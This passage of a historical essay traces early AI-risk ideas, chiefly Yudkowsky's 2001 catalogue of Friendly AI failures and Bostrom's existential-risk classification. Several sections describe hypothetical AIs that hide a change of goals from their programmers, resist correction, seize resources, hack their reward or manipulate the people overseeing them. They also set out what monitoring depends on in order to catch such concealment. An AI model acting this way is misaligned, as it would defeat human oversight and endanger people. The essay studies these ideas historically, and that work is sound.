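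The paper discusses danger in one paragraph near the end, which Bostrom rewrote. The 1997 version mentions dangers to "the continued existence of the human species" and says that whether they can be contained is contentious. In the 1998 revision, the contentious question is whether programmers can design a superintelligence's motivations to guarantee obedience, or "at least non-harmfulness". The problem had shifted from restraining a dangerous machine to building one motivated not to do harm. (The web copy of the revision has postscripts up to 2008, but Bostrom dated each of them, so the main text is probably from 1998.) Both versions conclude that if no guarantee is possible, people will probably build superintelligence anyway.

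Bostrom wrote more about motivation in his comment on Vinge. He thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake, and that it would never change its most fundamental values. He rejected the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and adopt a worthier goal, which he considered at most a fact about human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, "except that it is hard to imagine why somebody would choose to build" one.

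This directly contradicts what Yudkowsky was arguing in the same discussion, and it comes close to the paperclip maximizer, which appeared five years later. It mainly leaves out how easily the accident could happen. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but he treated this as a blunder that competent people would avoid. If the right values are hard to specify, a superintelligence could end up valuing park benches without anyone choosing that goal.

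### Joy, relinquishment and the Foresight guidelines

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves and small groups could use them. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research, which he called relinquishment.

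The same month, Joy appeared on a panel at Stanford that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organized on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. One subscriber attended and sent a report to the Extropians list. Joy spoke mainly about the danger of engineered germs, which he thought a few deranged people could soon make at home, and he put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50%. The subscriber considered many of these concerns valid, and added that neither the other panelists nor the list seemed to dismiss extinction as a real possibility, but objected to Joy's "scaremonger/authoritarian approach". Joy had given few details of what he proposed beyond arms-control treaties, inspections and, once, strict liability for companies.

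Nanotechnology's supporters preferred a set of guidelines from the Foresight Institute to a ban. Participants at a workshop in Monterey, California, drafted them in February 1999, and a revised version followed in June 2000. Under the guidelines, developers should design safety into the machines so that no ban is necessary. A replicator must not be able to copy itself in the natural environment. Designers can ensure this by making it depend on a fuel that does not occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside.

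Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, promoted the broadcast method at Stanford. The subscriber objected that a machine that accepts broadcast instructions can also accept malicious ones if its security has a flaw, and that it would be simpler and safer to build machines that do one job and then stop working. Drexler's old difficulty with voluntary limits was more serious, since Joy mainly feared people who would ignore them.

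According to the same report, the Stanford panel in effect held two debates. One was about whether to relinquish dangerous technology, with germs and nanomachines as the examples. The other was about how quickly machine intelligence would come, with Kurzweil and Moravec arguing that it would come quickly and the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza opposing them. The panel therefore discussed AI mainly as something to forecast and nanotechnology as something that needed safety rules.

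### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to help bring about the Singularity. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, and on 5 September he defended its approach on the Extropians list in a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

Lorrey thought an AI would naturally be friendly. It would understand that it owed its existence to its creators and still needed their help to become independent. It would learn how markets work and solve people's problems in exchange for more processing power and autonomy. Lorrey considered a psychopathic machine to be malfunctioning and expected oversight systems to "put down" any that appeared.

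Yudkowsky replied that Lorrey was assuming a built-in desire for independence without explaining how it would get into the machine. He argued that although evolution had shaped the people who would build the AI, the AI would not necessarily share their evolved behavior. Later that day Lorrey predicted that the AI would at least be curious, as humans, apes and dolphins are. Yudkowsky called this a "non sequitur", because all of Lorrey's examples had evolved.

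The reply works against the arguments from gratitude and curiosity, but less well against the argument from trade. An AI with almost any goal could use more computing power and fewer restrictions, so it might seek both without an evolved drive to do so. While it was weak, it might well earn them by being useful. But Lorrey's argument lacks a reason for the AI to keep cooperating once it no longer needs anyone.

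Yudkowsky had no faith in oversight either, because the overseers would have to be more intelligent than the AI. He extended Vinge's argument about confinement by arguing that an AI that can show a single line of text on a monitor in a guarded laboratory can affect the physical world, because it can affect the person who reads it. When Lorrey objected that you don't hand a three-year-old the controls to nuclear bombs, Yudkowsky answered, "Mikey, we don't have a choice."

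In 1998 he had expected a superintelligence to discover the right goals, whatever its programmers did. In these posts, two years later, he thought the programmers had to design a friendly AI and get it right the first time. But he still rejected the whole idea of control, and insisted that programmers should give the AI only reasons that they accepted themselves. He also still relied heavily on the AI's intelligence. He expected that a smart enough AI would make no mistakes when it reprogrammed itself, and that one that wasn't smart enough would realize this and help to add safeguards against mistakes "that would interfere with its own goals". Such safeguards protect whatever goals the AI has, including any that the programmers got wrong.

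In late October, list members discussed "friendly AI" research, with the phrase still in quotation marks in the subject line. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book on the Singularity in 1997, doubted that the idea would appeal to mainstream AI researchers. He thought they would find it as premature as checking whether a horse and buggy's windshield could survive the sound barrier, though he did not share this view. Yudkowsky likened the comparison to an old argument against gray goo, that escaped nanomachines were as unlikely as a car that runs wild and learns to live off tree sap. He wrote that he would start worrying about cars on the day they learned to reproduce, and left readers to imagine "a self-improving horse and buggy". Yudkowsky answered the comparison but not the practical doubt, because researchers who thought self-improving programs were not coming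 soon had no reason to put this work ahead of their own.

### Dangers with and without names

*"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) offers an explanation of why transhumanists imagined the future as they did. It distinguishes Promethean, spontaneous and scalar visions of a posthuman future and connects them with liberal ideas about who makes history: the free individual who uses technology on himself, the market that organizes knowledge, and the rational summing of individual interests over the long term.

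The market idea fits the posts well. Hanson and More both expected the economy to absorb superintelligence, and Lorrey expected an AI to behave like a good trader. People who trust markets and individuals to handle change will worry more about whoever might interfere with them, and the reaction to Joy is an example. Yudkowsky's 1998 position fits much less well. He was willing to let a superintelligence overrule every individual interest, including his own, and he expected human society to "evaporate".

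Subscribers also worried about falling behind. Finney wrote of "social shear", in which some people push ahead as fast as they can while others hang back. Sandberg examined "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He thought them unlikely, because rivals and earlier prototypes would exist, and noted that the United States had failed to control the spread of nuclear weapons. Bostrom took the possibility of a single power controlling the world more seriously and called it a singleton. By September 1998 the word was familiar enough that another subscriber, Mitchell Porter, joked that he had confirmed the "singleton thesis" by flipping a coin.

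| Danger | View on the list, 1996 to 2000 | Name then in use |
|---|---|---|
| Nanomachines copy themselves out of control | Serious, but good design could prevent it | Gray goo |
| One group gains control of everything | Sandberg doubted it, Bostrom did not rule it out | Dominant technology, singleton |
| Some people cannot keep up | Finney thought it possible | Social shear |
| Governments stop research | A reason to oppose Joy | Relinquishment |
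| An AI's instructions change their meaning | Yudkowsky's reason for imposing none | None found |
| An AI pursues a worthless goal | Bostrom could not see why anyone would build it | None found |
| An AI has a use for people's atoms | Yudkowsky thought it an open question | None found |

The entry about atoms comes from Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis*, the nearest thing to a classification of AI outcomes in these years. He asked whether superintelligences would need matter and energy, whether they would value people, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value people, everyone would die. He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and did not have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. He also listed sixteen ways the world might avoid a full Singularity or keep a place for ordinary humans. The last was that superintelligences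 might keep arbitrary goals, perhaps ones their programmers gave them, which he listed under "Weird motivations" and rated "very slightly plausible".

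## 2000 to 2001: Friendly AI and its catalogue of failures

In September 2000, Yudkowsky set aside a long paper on AI design to write a short companion piece on friendliness. On 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he told the Extropians list that the piece was now more than twice as long as the rest of the paper, and he invited comments on a draft. The draft's table of contents marks five entries "FoF", for "Failure of Friendliness", his term for any way an AI meant to be Friendly does harm or stops being Friendly. The five are non-malicious mistake, autonomic blindness, subgoal stomp and two kinds of wireheading. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the finished version that the Singularity Institute published on 15 June, kept all five names and contains the most detailed early list of ways an AI could go wrong.

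Yudkowsky judged each failure both by what he expected to happen and by what a careful engineer should assume. He explained the difference with a toll bridge. Someone cautiously estimating the bridge's revenue will assume that half as many people cross as expected, while someone cautiously designing it will assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. For AI, the cautious design assumptions were a hard takeoff lasting weeks or hours (which he also thought was the most likely outcome), an AI with its own nanotechnology, thoughts that the programmers can't read, and programmers who make basic philosophical mistakes. He could therefore propose a defense against a failure even if he considered it very improbable.

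Yudkowsky thought programmers were almost certain to make mistakes, so he spent little of the book on rules of good behavior. The Alignment Forum's short summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, accurately describes the book's subject as the design of goal systems rather than the content of the goals. He wanted an AI that would try to find out what Friendliness is and correct what its programmers had got wrong. His working assumption about the goals' content was that the AI should respect each person's own choices. It should not kill, hurt or alter people against their will, and should try to do what they ask.

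### Supergoals and subgoals

In Yudkowsky's model, an AI predicts the result of each available action and takes the action with the best predicted result. Its supergoals are ends in themselves, while its subgoals matter only because it expects them to lead to a supergoal. For example, a person opens a car door to get in, gets in to drive to work, and works to make money. If the car keys are missing, opening the door is no longer worthwhile, and taking the train replaces it as a subgoal.

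He described the mathematics in words. In symbols, the desirability of an action *a* is

D(a) = Σ P(w | a) × [d₁f₁(w) + d₂f₂(w) + …]

where the sum runs over every world *w* that could result, P(w | a) is the probability of that world if the AI takes the action, f₁(w) is how far that world fulfills the first supergoal, and d₁ is how much that supergoal matters. Subgoals do not appear in the formula. An AI with unlimited computing power would not need them, but a real one can't predict whole worlds for every action, so it stores intermediate results. Suppose that doing A leads to a future worth 23.75 and not doing A leads to one worth 8.94. The value of A is the difference, 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of bringing about A then inherits 83% of that value, or 12.29.

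A subgoal therefore has value only because it is predicted to lead to a goal, and it loses that value when the prediction fails. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI with a camera, a microphone and a monitor, whose goal is to cause a loud noise, worth 100 points. During a thunderstorm it notices that loud noises follow flashes of light, and it becomes 80% confident that flashes cause noise. Flashing its own monitor subtracts only 1 point, so it values doing so at about 74. It flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Its confidence drops to 17% and the value of another flash to about 15, so it tries again. After the second failure its confidence is about 1% and the value is just below zero, so it stops. In a different design, where value spreads to anything *associated* with a goal, flashes themselves would gain value, and the AI would keep making them even when no noise followed.

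Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to be the AI's only supergoal. The AI would improve itself because a more capable AI could help people more, and it would be curious because curiosity leads to useful discoveries. Friendliness would never have to override a harmful plan, because a plan that did not serve Friendliness would have no value to the AI.

### The predictive horizon

The guarantee holds only for the consequences that the AI works out. Computing power limits its predictive horizon, which is how far it follows those consequences. Yudkowsky compared opening a bottle of Coke with dropping a refrigerator from a third-story window. An AI may know all about gravity and human bodies, and care about people, but if it gives the refrigerator as little thought as the bottle, it will not notice the pedestrian below.

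People recognize dangerous actions almost without effort, because each conscious thought draws on the whole brain, which Yudkowsky put at about 10¹⁴ synapses running at 200 cycles a second. He imagined an early AI with 32 processors running at two billion cycles a second. It would have many more thoughts than a person but much less capacity for recognizing patterns to apply to each one. He thought it could easily be hundreds of times worse than a person at noticing that an action might be dangerous.

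He proposed checking plans in layers. The AI forms a plan using rules of thumb that need little computation, then examines the finished plan once. It first checks whether this kind of action could have large or irreversible effects, and if so, it uses much more computing power to examine the consequences. This takes far less computation than examining every alternative. He conceded that considering a problem afterwards only partly makes up for ignoring it while forming the plan, and he called the method an interim solution.

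### Honest mistakes

A non-malicious mistake is an action that defeats the AI's own supergoals because the AI lacks knowledge or doesn't look far enough ahead. Yudkowsky put it among the least frightening failures, because the AI would regret the result as much as anyone, trace the cause and change itself to make similar mistakes less likely. He expected such mistakes to become rarer as the AI became more intelligent, and thought they would probably no longer matter by the time it could do great damage. He also argued that people take risks partly because their competitors do, but an AI that became powerful before it became careful could put off a dangerous action for weeks or years until it understood the consequences.

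Yudkowsky also expected milder or more obvious failures to come first. Programmers would see about a hundred innocent errors before one that damaged Friendliness, dozens of crashes before a catastrophic failure, and dozens of obvious catastrophic failures before one that nobody noticed. If they had never seen an innocent error cause a catastrophe, they could be fairly confident that none had. This inference works for errors as visible as crashes, but it is much weaker for an error that gives the AI a reason to hide it, because programmers might see nothing whether or not the error had occurred. Yudkowsky saw this, and reversed each reassurance to describe a "Nightmare Scenario" in which a young AI makes an innocent error that wrecks its whole goal system, at a stage when it is too immature to find the error but already able to conceal it.

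Autonomic blindness is a mistake of the same general kind, spread over many small decisions. An AI might make thousands of choices a second, each too minor to deserve much thought. It would notice a plan to erase one bit in every byte of its memory, but it might not notice a million separate choices that each did so in a 64-kilobyte block, because each would be too small to trigger a check for large effects. Yudkowsky preferred to solve this with an AI that understands its own workings well enough to be aware of anything big it is doing. Until then, programmers could sample the small decisions at random and look for suspicious coincidences, or force every action in the outside world through a single slow channel. He estimated that no AI capable of harming even one person would fail in this way.

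### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

The book's best-known example is an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproven conjecture about prime numbers. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, killing everyone. According to the wiki of the forum LessWrong, the idea possibly comes from Minsky, in slightly different wording. Yudkowsky classed it as a "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal overrides the supergoal it was meant to serve.

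The numbers in this example are invented. A proof is worth 10 points to the AI. Converting the solar system into computers has a 99% chance of producing one, and working on existing computers has a 60% chance. An AI that cares about people counts each unwanted death as a loss of 100 points, and there are six billion people.

| Supergoal and horizon | Convert the solar system | Use existing computers | The AI's choice |
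|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness, short horizon | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 0.60 × 10 = 6 | Convert |
| Friendliness, long horizon | 0 − 600 billion | 6 | Existing computers |
| The proof alone, long horizon | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 6 | Convert |

With the short horizon, the AI stops calculating once it has a proof, so it doesn't count the deaths. With the long horizon it counts them, and it also gives the proof no value because the person who asked for it is dead. In the last row the AI predicts the same deaths but gives them no weight, so the score returns to 9.9, and a longer horizon would not change it.

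These two failures call for different remedies. An AI with the short horizon is making a mistake by its own standards, and more knowledge and computing power will help it. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a crude rule, such as counting the grams of matter a plan affects, would be enough to trigger a closer look. He also thought that an AI able to convert the solar system would be intelligent enough to see the problem, and that smaller mistakes in the laboratory would give plenty of warning. An AI whose only supergoal is the proof is not making a mistake by its own standards, so more intelligence would just make it better at carrying out the plan.

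He thought only "sheer gibbering stupidity" would lead anyone to build the second kind. A person who wants a proof has a purpose for it and wouldn't kill to get it, but a programmer who copies the request into the AI as a supergoal leaves all of that out. He described the same loss on a small scale in a traffic controller whose only goal is to reduce congestion. It runs over pedestrians to keep the cars moving because it has never considered whether this is bad. This is a good argument against deliberately giving an AI a narrow goal, but it assumes that the programmers know which goal they have given it. They could also leave something out by accident.

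Habituation is a slower version of the subgoal stomp. Suppose a programmer asks the AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks, then asks one day at 7:13. The AI, used to starting its answer with "six", replies "six-thirteen". Yudkowsky chose an error no human would make so that readers would not imagine a human motive behind it. He expected a mature AI to foresee and prevent such habits, but made an exception for habits in how the AI edits its own goals. These could cause a catastrophic failure, so the AI should examine every decision to edit its goals consciously and with a long horizon.

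### When the supergoal itself is wrong

To handle mistakes in the supergoal, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat its current goals as a guess about what its programmers meant. He called this "external reference semantics", because the goal refers to something outside the AI that the AI may be wrong about. The programmers' words, and even their code, are then inconclusive evidence of what they meant.

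He illustrated it with four imaginary AIs whose programmer tells them to love their mother and father. All of them conclude that they should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first refuses to be corrected, because changing its goals would mean fewer copies. The second has a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with its goals, so it offers to rewire his brain until he is. The third understands that his objection is evidence that it misunderstood, and agrees to change, but it has already converted the Midwest. The fourth remembers that it has got its goals wrong before, and that a ten-second delay does much less harm than accidentally destroying the Midwest, so it asks the programmer before acting.

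In the second case, an AI whose goal is human approval has a reason to change the human, even though that goal seems a natural way to keep the AI correctable. Yudkowsky's solution was to make the goal depend on how the approval comes about. A programmer's opinion is evidence because he has thought about the question, and it stops being evidence if the AI has rewired him. The AI must therefore distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influences on its goals. Yudkowsky called this part of the design "causal validity semantics" but did not provide a working program for it.

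In 1998 he had expected imposed goals to disappear as an AI redesigned itself. He now held that a Friendly AI would keep its Friendliness because it would judge every proposed change by the goals it already had. But he still hoped that good enough reasoning would lead different AIs to nearly the same morality. Ideally, programmers would choose only whether to make the AI Friendly, and every team that chose to do so would end up with the same Friendly AI.

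### Wireheading

Wireheading means that a system tampers with its own measure of success instead of achieving its goal. Yudkowsky first discussed it as an objection that people often raised. They argued that every goal system needs some signal that it has succeeded, so a sufficiently intelligent AI will realize that it really wants the signal and will fill the solar system with computers to store an ever larger number.

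He gave three replies. He argued first that the signal need not be anything like pleasure, because an AI can notice its success with an ordinary thought. Second, if an AI did confuse the signal with success, it could just as well confuse its *belief* about the signal with the signal, and then it would not need to store any large numbers. His best reply was that before an AI tampers with anything, it imagines the resulting future and judges it by the goals it has now. An AI that wants to help people sees a future in which nobody gets any help and a counter reads very high, and its reaction, in his words, is "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy!"

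This last argument holds for an AI that plans with goals about the outside world, but it doesn't show that every AI is built that way. A system shaped by a process that strengthens whatever raises the signal may be closer to the machine that came to value flashes. Yudkowsky denied only that wireheading was inevitable. He accepted that it could happen as a malfunction, and even that an error is more likely to attach value to something inside the AI than to an arbitrary object outside it.

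His other kind of wireheading had already happened in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb, or heuristics, and scored each one by how much it contributed to new discoveries. Lenat reported in 1983 that one heuristic had quickly scored close to the maximum of 999. His team found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers after other heuristics made valuable discoveries. Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, and it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

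Lenat solved the problem by putting a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. Yudkowsky thought this would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not for one that understands and rewrites its whole design. He proposed enforcing the same ban through the AI's beliefs. The programmers would tell the AI that changes to its goal system are very likely to be harmful, so it would avoid them. It could relax the ban as it became better at predicting the effects of a particular change. He considered Eurisko's behavior an honest mistake by a program too simple to foresee the consequences, so he expected a more intelligent AI to avoid it.

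An AI could become clever enough to find ways of raising its score well before it is reliable enough to judge whether it should. Lenat's lock would prevent this in the meantime if the AI can't get around it, but a belief that the AI can revise may not.

### Convergent subgoals

Yudkowsky used the term "convergent" for subgoals that are useful for almost any supergoal. His main example was becoming more effective. Nearly any goal is also more likely to be achieved if something with that goal exists in the future, and an AI's own survival is a simple way to arrange that. The AI would have this reason to survive even without a survival instinct, and a second AI with identical goals would serve just as well, wherever it came from. The exceptions include an AI with a single task that nobody can undo, which has no reason to survive after finishing it, and an AI whose goal is to shut itself down,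 which has a reason not to survive.

The idea filled the main gap in Yudkowsky's debate with Lorrey, who had expected an AI to cooperate because trade would benefit it. Yudkowsky now agreed that cooperation is a convergent subgoal for a while. An AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake will get along with people as long as they can help or hurt it, and so will one that wants to exterminate them. Once an AI is strong enough to do without people, it no longer has this reason to cooperate. If it is to keep cooperating after that, the cooperation has to come from its goals, and he thought building unconditional Friendliness would be no harder than building lasting gratitude.

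Yudkowsky sorted convergent subgoals into those designers could use and those they should avoid. Self-improvement and curiosity were useful because a Friendly AI needs both. He wanted to avoid the subgoal of preserving the AI's current supergoals, which would make it resist correction, and the subgoal of converting human bodies into computronium. Even if the last atoms in the solar system added very little to what an AI could achieve, that small gain would be enough reason to use them unless its goals gave value to what was already there.

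Yudkowsky concluded that convergent subgoals are "not a killer problem for Friendly AI", because a Friendly AI would see that dismantling people defeats its purpose and so would never form that subgoal. But he also said that this convergence was the main reason to make sure that the first superintelligence was Friendly. Convergent subgoals are harmless if the supergoal is right, but almost any error in it leads to the same disaster, so a supergoal that is only nearly right gives little protection.

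### An AI that hides what it has become

In a catastrophic failure of Friendliness, the AI stops wanting to be Friendly. Yudkowsky argued that if the AI understands people well enough, it will realize that its programmers would change it back if they knew, so its best course is to pretend to be Friendly until it becomes a superintelligence.

The AI might instead offer a bargain, such as agreeing to stay on a disk until the law allows it citizenship. Yudkowsky doubted that this would appeal to every AI. People value their first million dollars more than their tenth, so most would prefer a safe share to a tiny chance of everything. But an AI might value each additional part of the solar system as much as the last. With six billion people, an equal share would be one part in six billion, so such an AI would prefer to fight if its chance of winning everything were better than one in six billion.

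His most thorough defense was a "flight recorder". If the hardware is completely predictable and the programmers record every input to the exact clock tick, they can later reconstruct the AI's mind at any moment of its life. That includes the moment when it decided to hide its intentions, before it had hidden anything. The AI would therefore have to fool every tool that anyone builds later, as well as the tools its programmers have at the time.

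Checking the whole record would take as much computing as the AI had used since it first ran, and people would have to write the analysis tools without the AI's help. Yudkowsky did not expect the Singularity Institute to be able to afford this. He instead suggested a "poor man's flight recorder", which writes a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to storage that the AI can't alter. He said this would work only if the intention to deceive is visible in the summary, a person can recognize it, and the system records it before the AI can disguise it.

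He also wanted the AI to follow a rule against concealing anything from its programmers. He argued that a young AI that concludes "I ought to hide this" may be right, but it is far more likely that something has gone wrong with it. It should therefore decide in advance to distrust that conclusion, however convincing the reasoning seems. He admitted that an AI that had already stopped being Friendly would have no reason to follow the rule, but before then the rule would give a Friendly AI a reason to help build safeguards against what it might become.

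He considered this failure the worst on the list, but unlikely in a well-designed AI. He thought a flight recorder would do far more to relieve anxiety than to reduce risk, but would reduce risk enough to be worth having for a project with plenty of money. He also looked for a way to test Friendliness by exposing the AI to false information, faulty hardware and tempting excuses for doing harm, and perhaps by adding an instinct to kill. He thought running such a damaged copy directly would be "vastly unsafe" because it might escape. His best idea was for the AI to simulate the damaged version inside its own mind and watch every thought, but he wasn't sure that this solved the problem.

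### Asimov's laws and the "adversarial attitude"

Most readers in 2001 would have thought of a simpler safeguard, the three laws that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. A robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders that don't conflict with this, and must protect itself unless the other two laws forbid it. In the stories, a robot's brain cannot work without the first law. Yudkowsky called this a "pipe dream". He argued that in an AI that can rewrite itself, a line of code only records that a programmer once thought it was a good idea. If the AI sees no reason for a rule, it will sooner or later remove the rule or reason its way around it. The programmers must then add a second rule to protect the first, and others to stop the AI from thinking about certain subjects, until every increase in its intelligence is a threat to them, a situation he called the "Adversarial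 Swamp".

He traced the appeal of such laws to the "adversarial attitude", the habit of expecting an AI to resent and rebel as an enslaved person would. Someone who is punched in the nose feels an evolved urge to hit back. A young AI would have to work out that the fist was aimed at it, that the person meant harm, and that hitting back might discourage others. Even then it would have no urge to hit back, and retaliation would be just one possible subgoal, probably a bad one.

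He thought the same habit lay behind stories in which a genie grants a wish in some horrible way. He distinguished a genie that twists the wish out of malice from a golem that doesn't understand it. People who decide to cross the street don't worry that they might pave it over or spend the rest of their lives crossing it, because they interpret their own intentions correctly. He therefore wanted an AI that would form the right intention for itself, and thought it pointless to draft ever more careful orders. The comparison is partly fair, but people manage this because they already have human common sense and purposes, and most of the problem is giving those to a machine.

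Yudkowsky rejected only those safeguards that the AI would want to remove. If the AI no longer wants to be Friendly, he wrote, "you've already lost." He argued that a Friendly AI would recommend precautions for another new and untested AI, and since it has no special attachment to itself, it should recommend the same ones for itself. But he told readers to "build minds, not tools", and warned that a programmer who starts thinking about "controlling" the AI has lost the right attitude for the job.

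This ruled out trying to get safe and useful work from an AI whose goals may be wrong, an aim researchers now pursue as "AI control". Yudkowsky's case against it is strong for a superintelligence that can rewrite all of its own code, but much weaker for an AI that can't. He had said that Lenat's locked code would probably work at first, but the early stage seemed unimportant to him because he expected it to last only weeks or hours. If takeoff is soft, people may spend years working with AIs that are capable, imperfectly Friendly and still possible to restrain, and they will need methods for that period.

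### The old names and the present ones

Several of the ideas in the 2001 catalogue are now standard in AI safety, mostly under other names. They include reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky called convergent subgoals. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect a different goal that it intends to pursue later.

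| Name in 2001 | Closest present name | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Non-malicious mistake | Capability failure | The old term assumes an AI that wants to correct the mistake |
| Autonomic blindness | None in common use | |
| Subgoal stomp, short horizon | Negative side effects | Today's term also covers harm that the AI foresees and ignores |
| Subgoal stomp, proof as the only supergoal | Outer misalignment | Yudkowsky blamed reckless programmers, but careful ones can also choose a wrong goal |
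| Wireheading 1 | Reward hacking | Most reward hacking exploits a badly designed task and leaves the AI's internal signal alone |
| Wireheading 2 | Reward hacking, reward tampering | A close match for what Eurisko did, but not for the claim that intelligence cures it |
| Convergent subgoals | Instrumental convergence | The idea is the same, but Yudkowsky thought it harmless in a Friendly AI |
| Catastrophic failure with concealment | Deceptive alignment | The AI of 2001 starts out Friendly and then changes |

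The last mismatch matters most because a deceptively aligned model may never have had the right goal, since training can produce good behavior without it. The book's closest parallel is a warning about evolution. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who copy an AI many times, change the copies at random and keep the ones that play the best chess. He argued that the AI's descendants would end up with the goal "win at chess", whatever goals the first AI had, because nothing else affects which of them survive. They would develop an instinct to protect their pawns but not their own memory. He thought evolution was unsafe and recommended against using it, although he feared that evolutionary projects might have ten times as much money as their rivals.

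Companies now build their models by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to improve a score. This is much more directed than random mutation, but it has the weakness he described. It selects for behavior, and more than one goal can produce the same behavior. The book's main remedies assume that programmers can write a goal into a system and explain to it what they meant. For systems that acquire their goals through training, his remarks on evolution are probably more relevant than most of his catalogue.

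Yudkowsky's ideas about concealment carry over better. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning closely resembles his "poor man's flight recorder". It depends on the first of his three conditions, that the intention to deceive is visible in what the monitor reads.

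## 2001 to 2002: the definition of existential risk

Yudkowsky's catalogue of failures covered a single technology. In the same months, Bostrom was listing everything that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave these dangers their name, sorted 23 of them into four classes and proposed rules for dealing with them. Two of the 23 involve a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The others include nuclear war, new diseases and asteroids.

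### From a talk to a journal

Bostrom presented an early version in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute's senior associates in Palo Alto. He then wrote a longer draft and asked for comments in a web notice, the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. In the notice, he wondered whether the draft might become a white paper for the institute. He introduced the paper's subject as "what I call 'existential risks'", so he evidently did not expect even these readers to know the term.

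Bostrom noted in a footnote to his advice on civil defense that he had written it before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that American defense priorities had since moved in the direction he wanted. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper on 1 March 2002, when he was at Yale. He thanked Hanson for comments and Joy for discussions.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky borrowed from each other. Bostrom cited version 0.9 of Yudkowsky's book on Friendly AI, a circulating draft, and Yudkowsky used Bostrom's definition and ranking in the finished version of 15 June 2001. The current copy of the book dates Bostrom's paper to 2002, so somebody must have updated the reference later. If the rest of the passage is unchanged, Bostrom's main list had reached its final length, and AI its final place on it, within about two months of the talk.

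### The grid and the definition

Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Three levels of scope and two of intensity make six kinds of risk, and he gave an example of each except the worst, which he marked with an X.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Car theft | Death |
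| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |

A terminal outcome kills its victims or does them severe, permanent harm. Bostrom's examples included death, permanent brain damage and a life sentence in prison for one person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a whole people. Existential risk therefore covers more than extinction. He defined it as a risk that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

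Bostrom used "probability" to mean the best estimate anyone can make at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still called the test the first man-made existential risk because, given what was known then, there was some chance of disaster. By the same standard, superintelligence can belong on the list of existential risks before anyone knows whether it can be built.

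Bostrom gave several reasons for treating these risks separately. As Drexler had argued about gray goo, people cannot learn from a disaster that allows no recovery. People's laws, moral habits and fears developed in response to smaller dangers. A country that pays to protect the whole species gets only a small share of the benefit, so each country has an incentive to pay too little.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

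Bostrom took the names of his four classes from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends and from the title of a book on general relativity. Three of the definitions depend on "posthumanity", which he used to mean a society of beings who live much longer and have much greater mental and physical abilities than people today.

| Class | What happens | Entries, in Bostrom's order |
|---|---|---|
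| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or by design | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology; nuclear war; shutdown of the computer simulation we may be living in; badly programmed superintelligence; an engineered germ; accidental gray goo; something unforeseen; a physics experiment; natural disease; an asteroid or comet; runaway global warming |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never become posthuman | Exhausted resources or a ruined environment; a world government or other static society that stops progress; a decline in inherited intelligence; technology that proves too difficult; something unforeseen |
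| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but as a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | Takeover by one uploaded mind; flawed superintelligence; a repressive world regime; something unforeseen |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually loses nearly everything of value | Evolution that wears away human values; hostile aliens; something unforeseen |

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, though he offered the order mainly as a starting point for discussion. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, and he took shrieks seriously.

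Bostrom divided the old worry about replicators into two entries on his list. Accidental gray goo came sixth, because engineers can guard against it with precautions like those in the Foresight guidelines. Deliberate misuse came first, because an attacker would omit them. He expected a destructive replicator to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defense against one, so there would probably be a dangerous period when the replicator was possible but the defense was not ready. Regulators would struggle to find the builders, because they need no rare isotopes or large factories. Even with a defense against small attacks, rival states might race to arm themselves, and each would have a reason to strike first.

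He did not divide AI risks in the same way. The bang and the shriek about faulty goals both describe a programming error, and none of the bangs involves someone deliberately using AI to kill. He discusses the intentions of a superintelligence's owners only under the repressive world regime.

### Where AI appears

| Place in the paper | What happens | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
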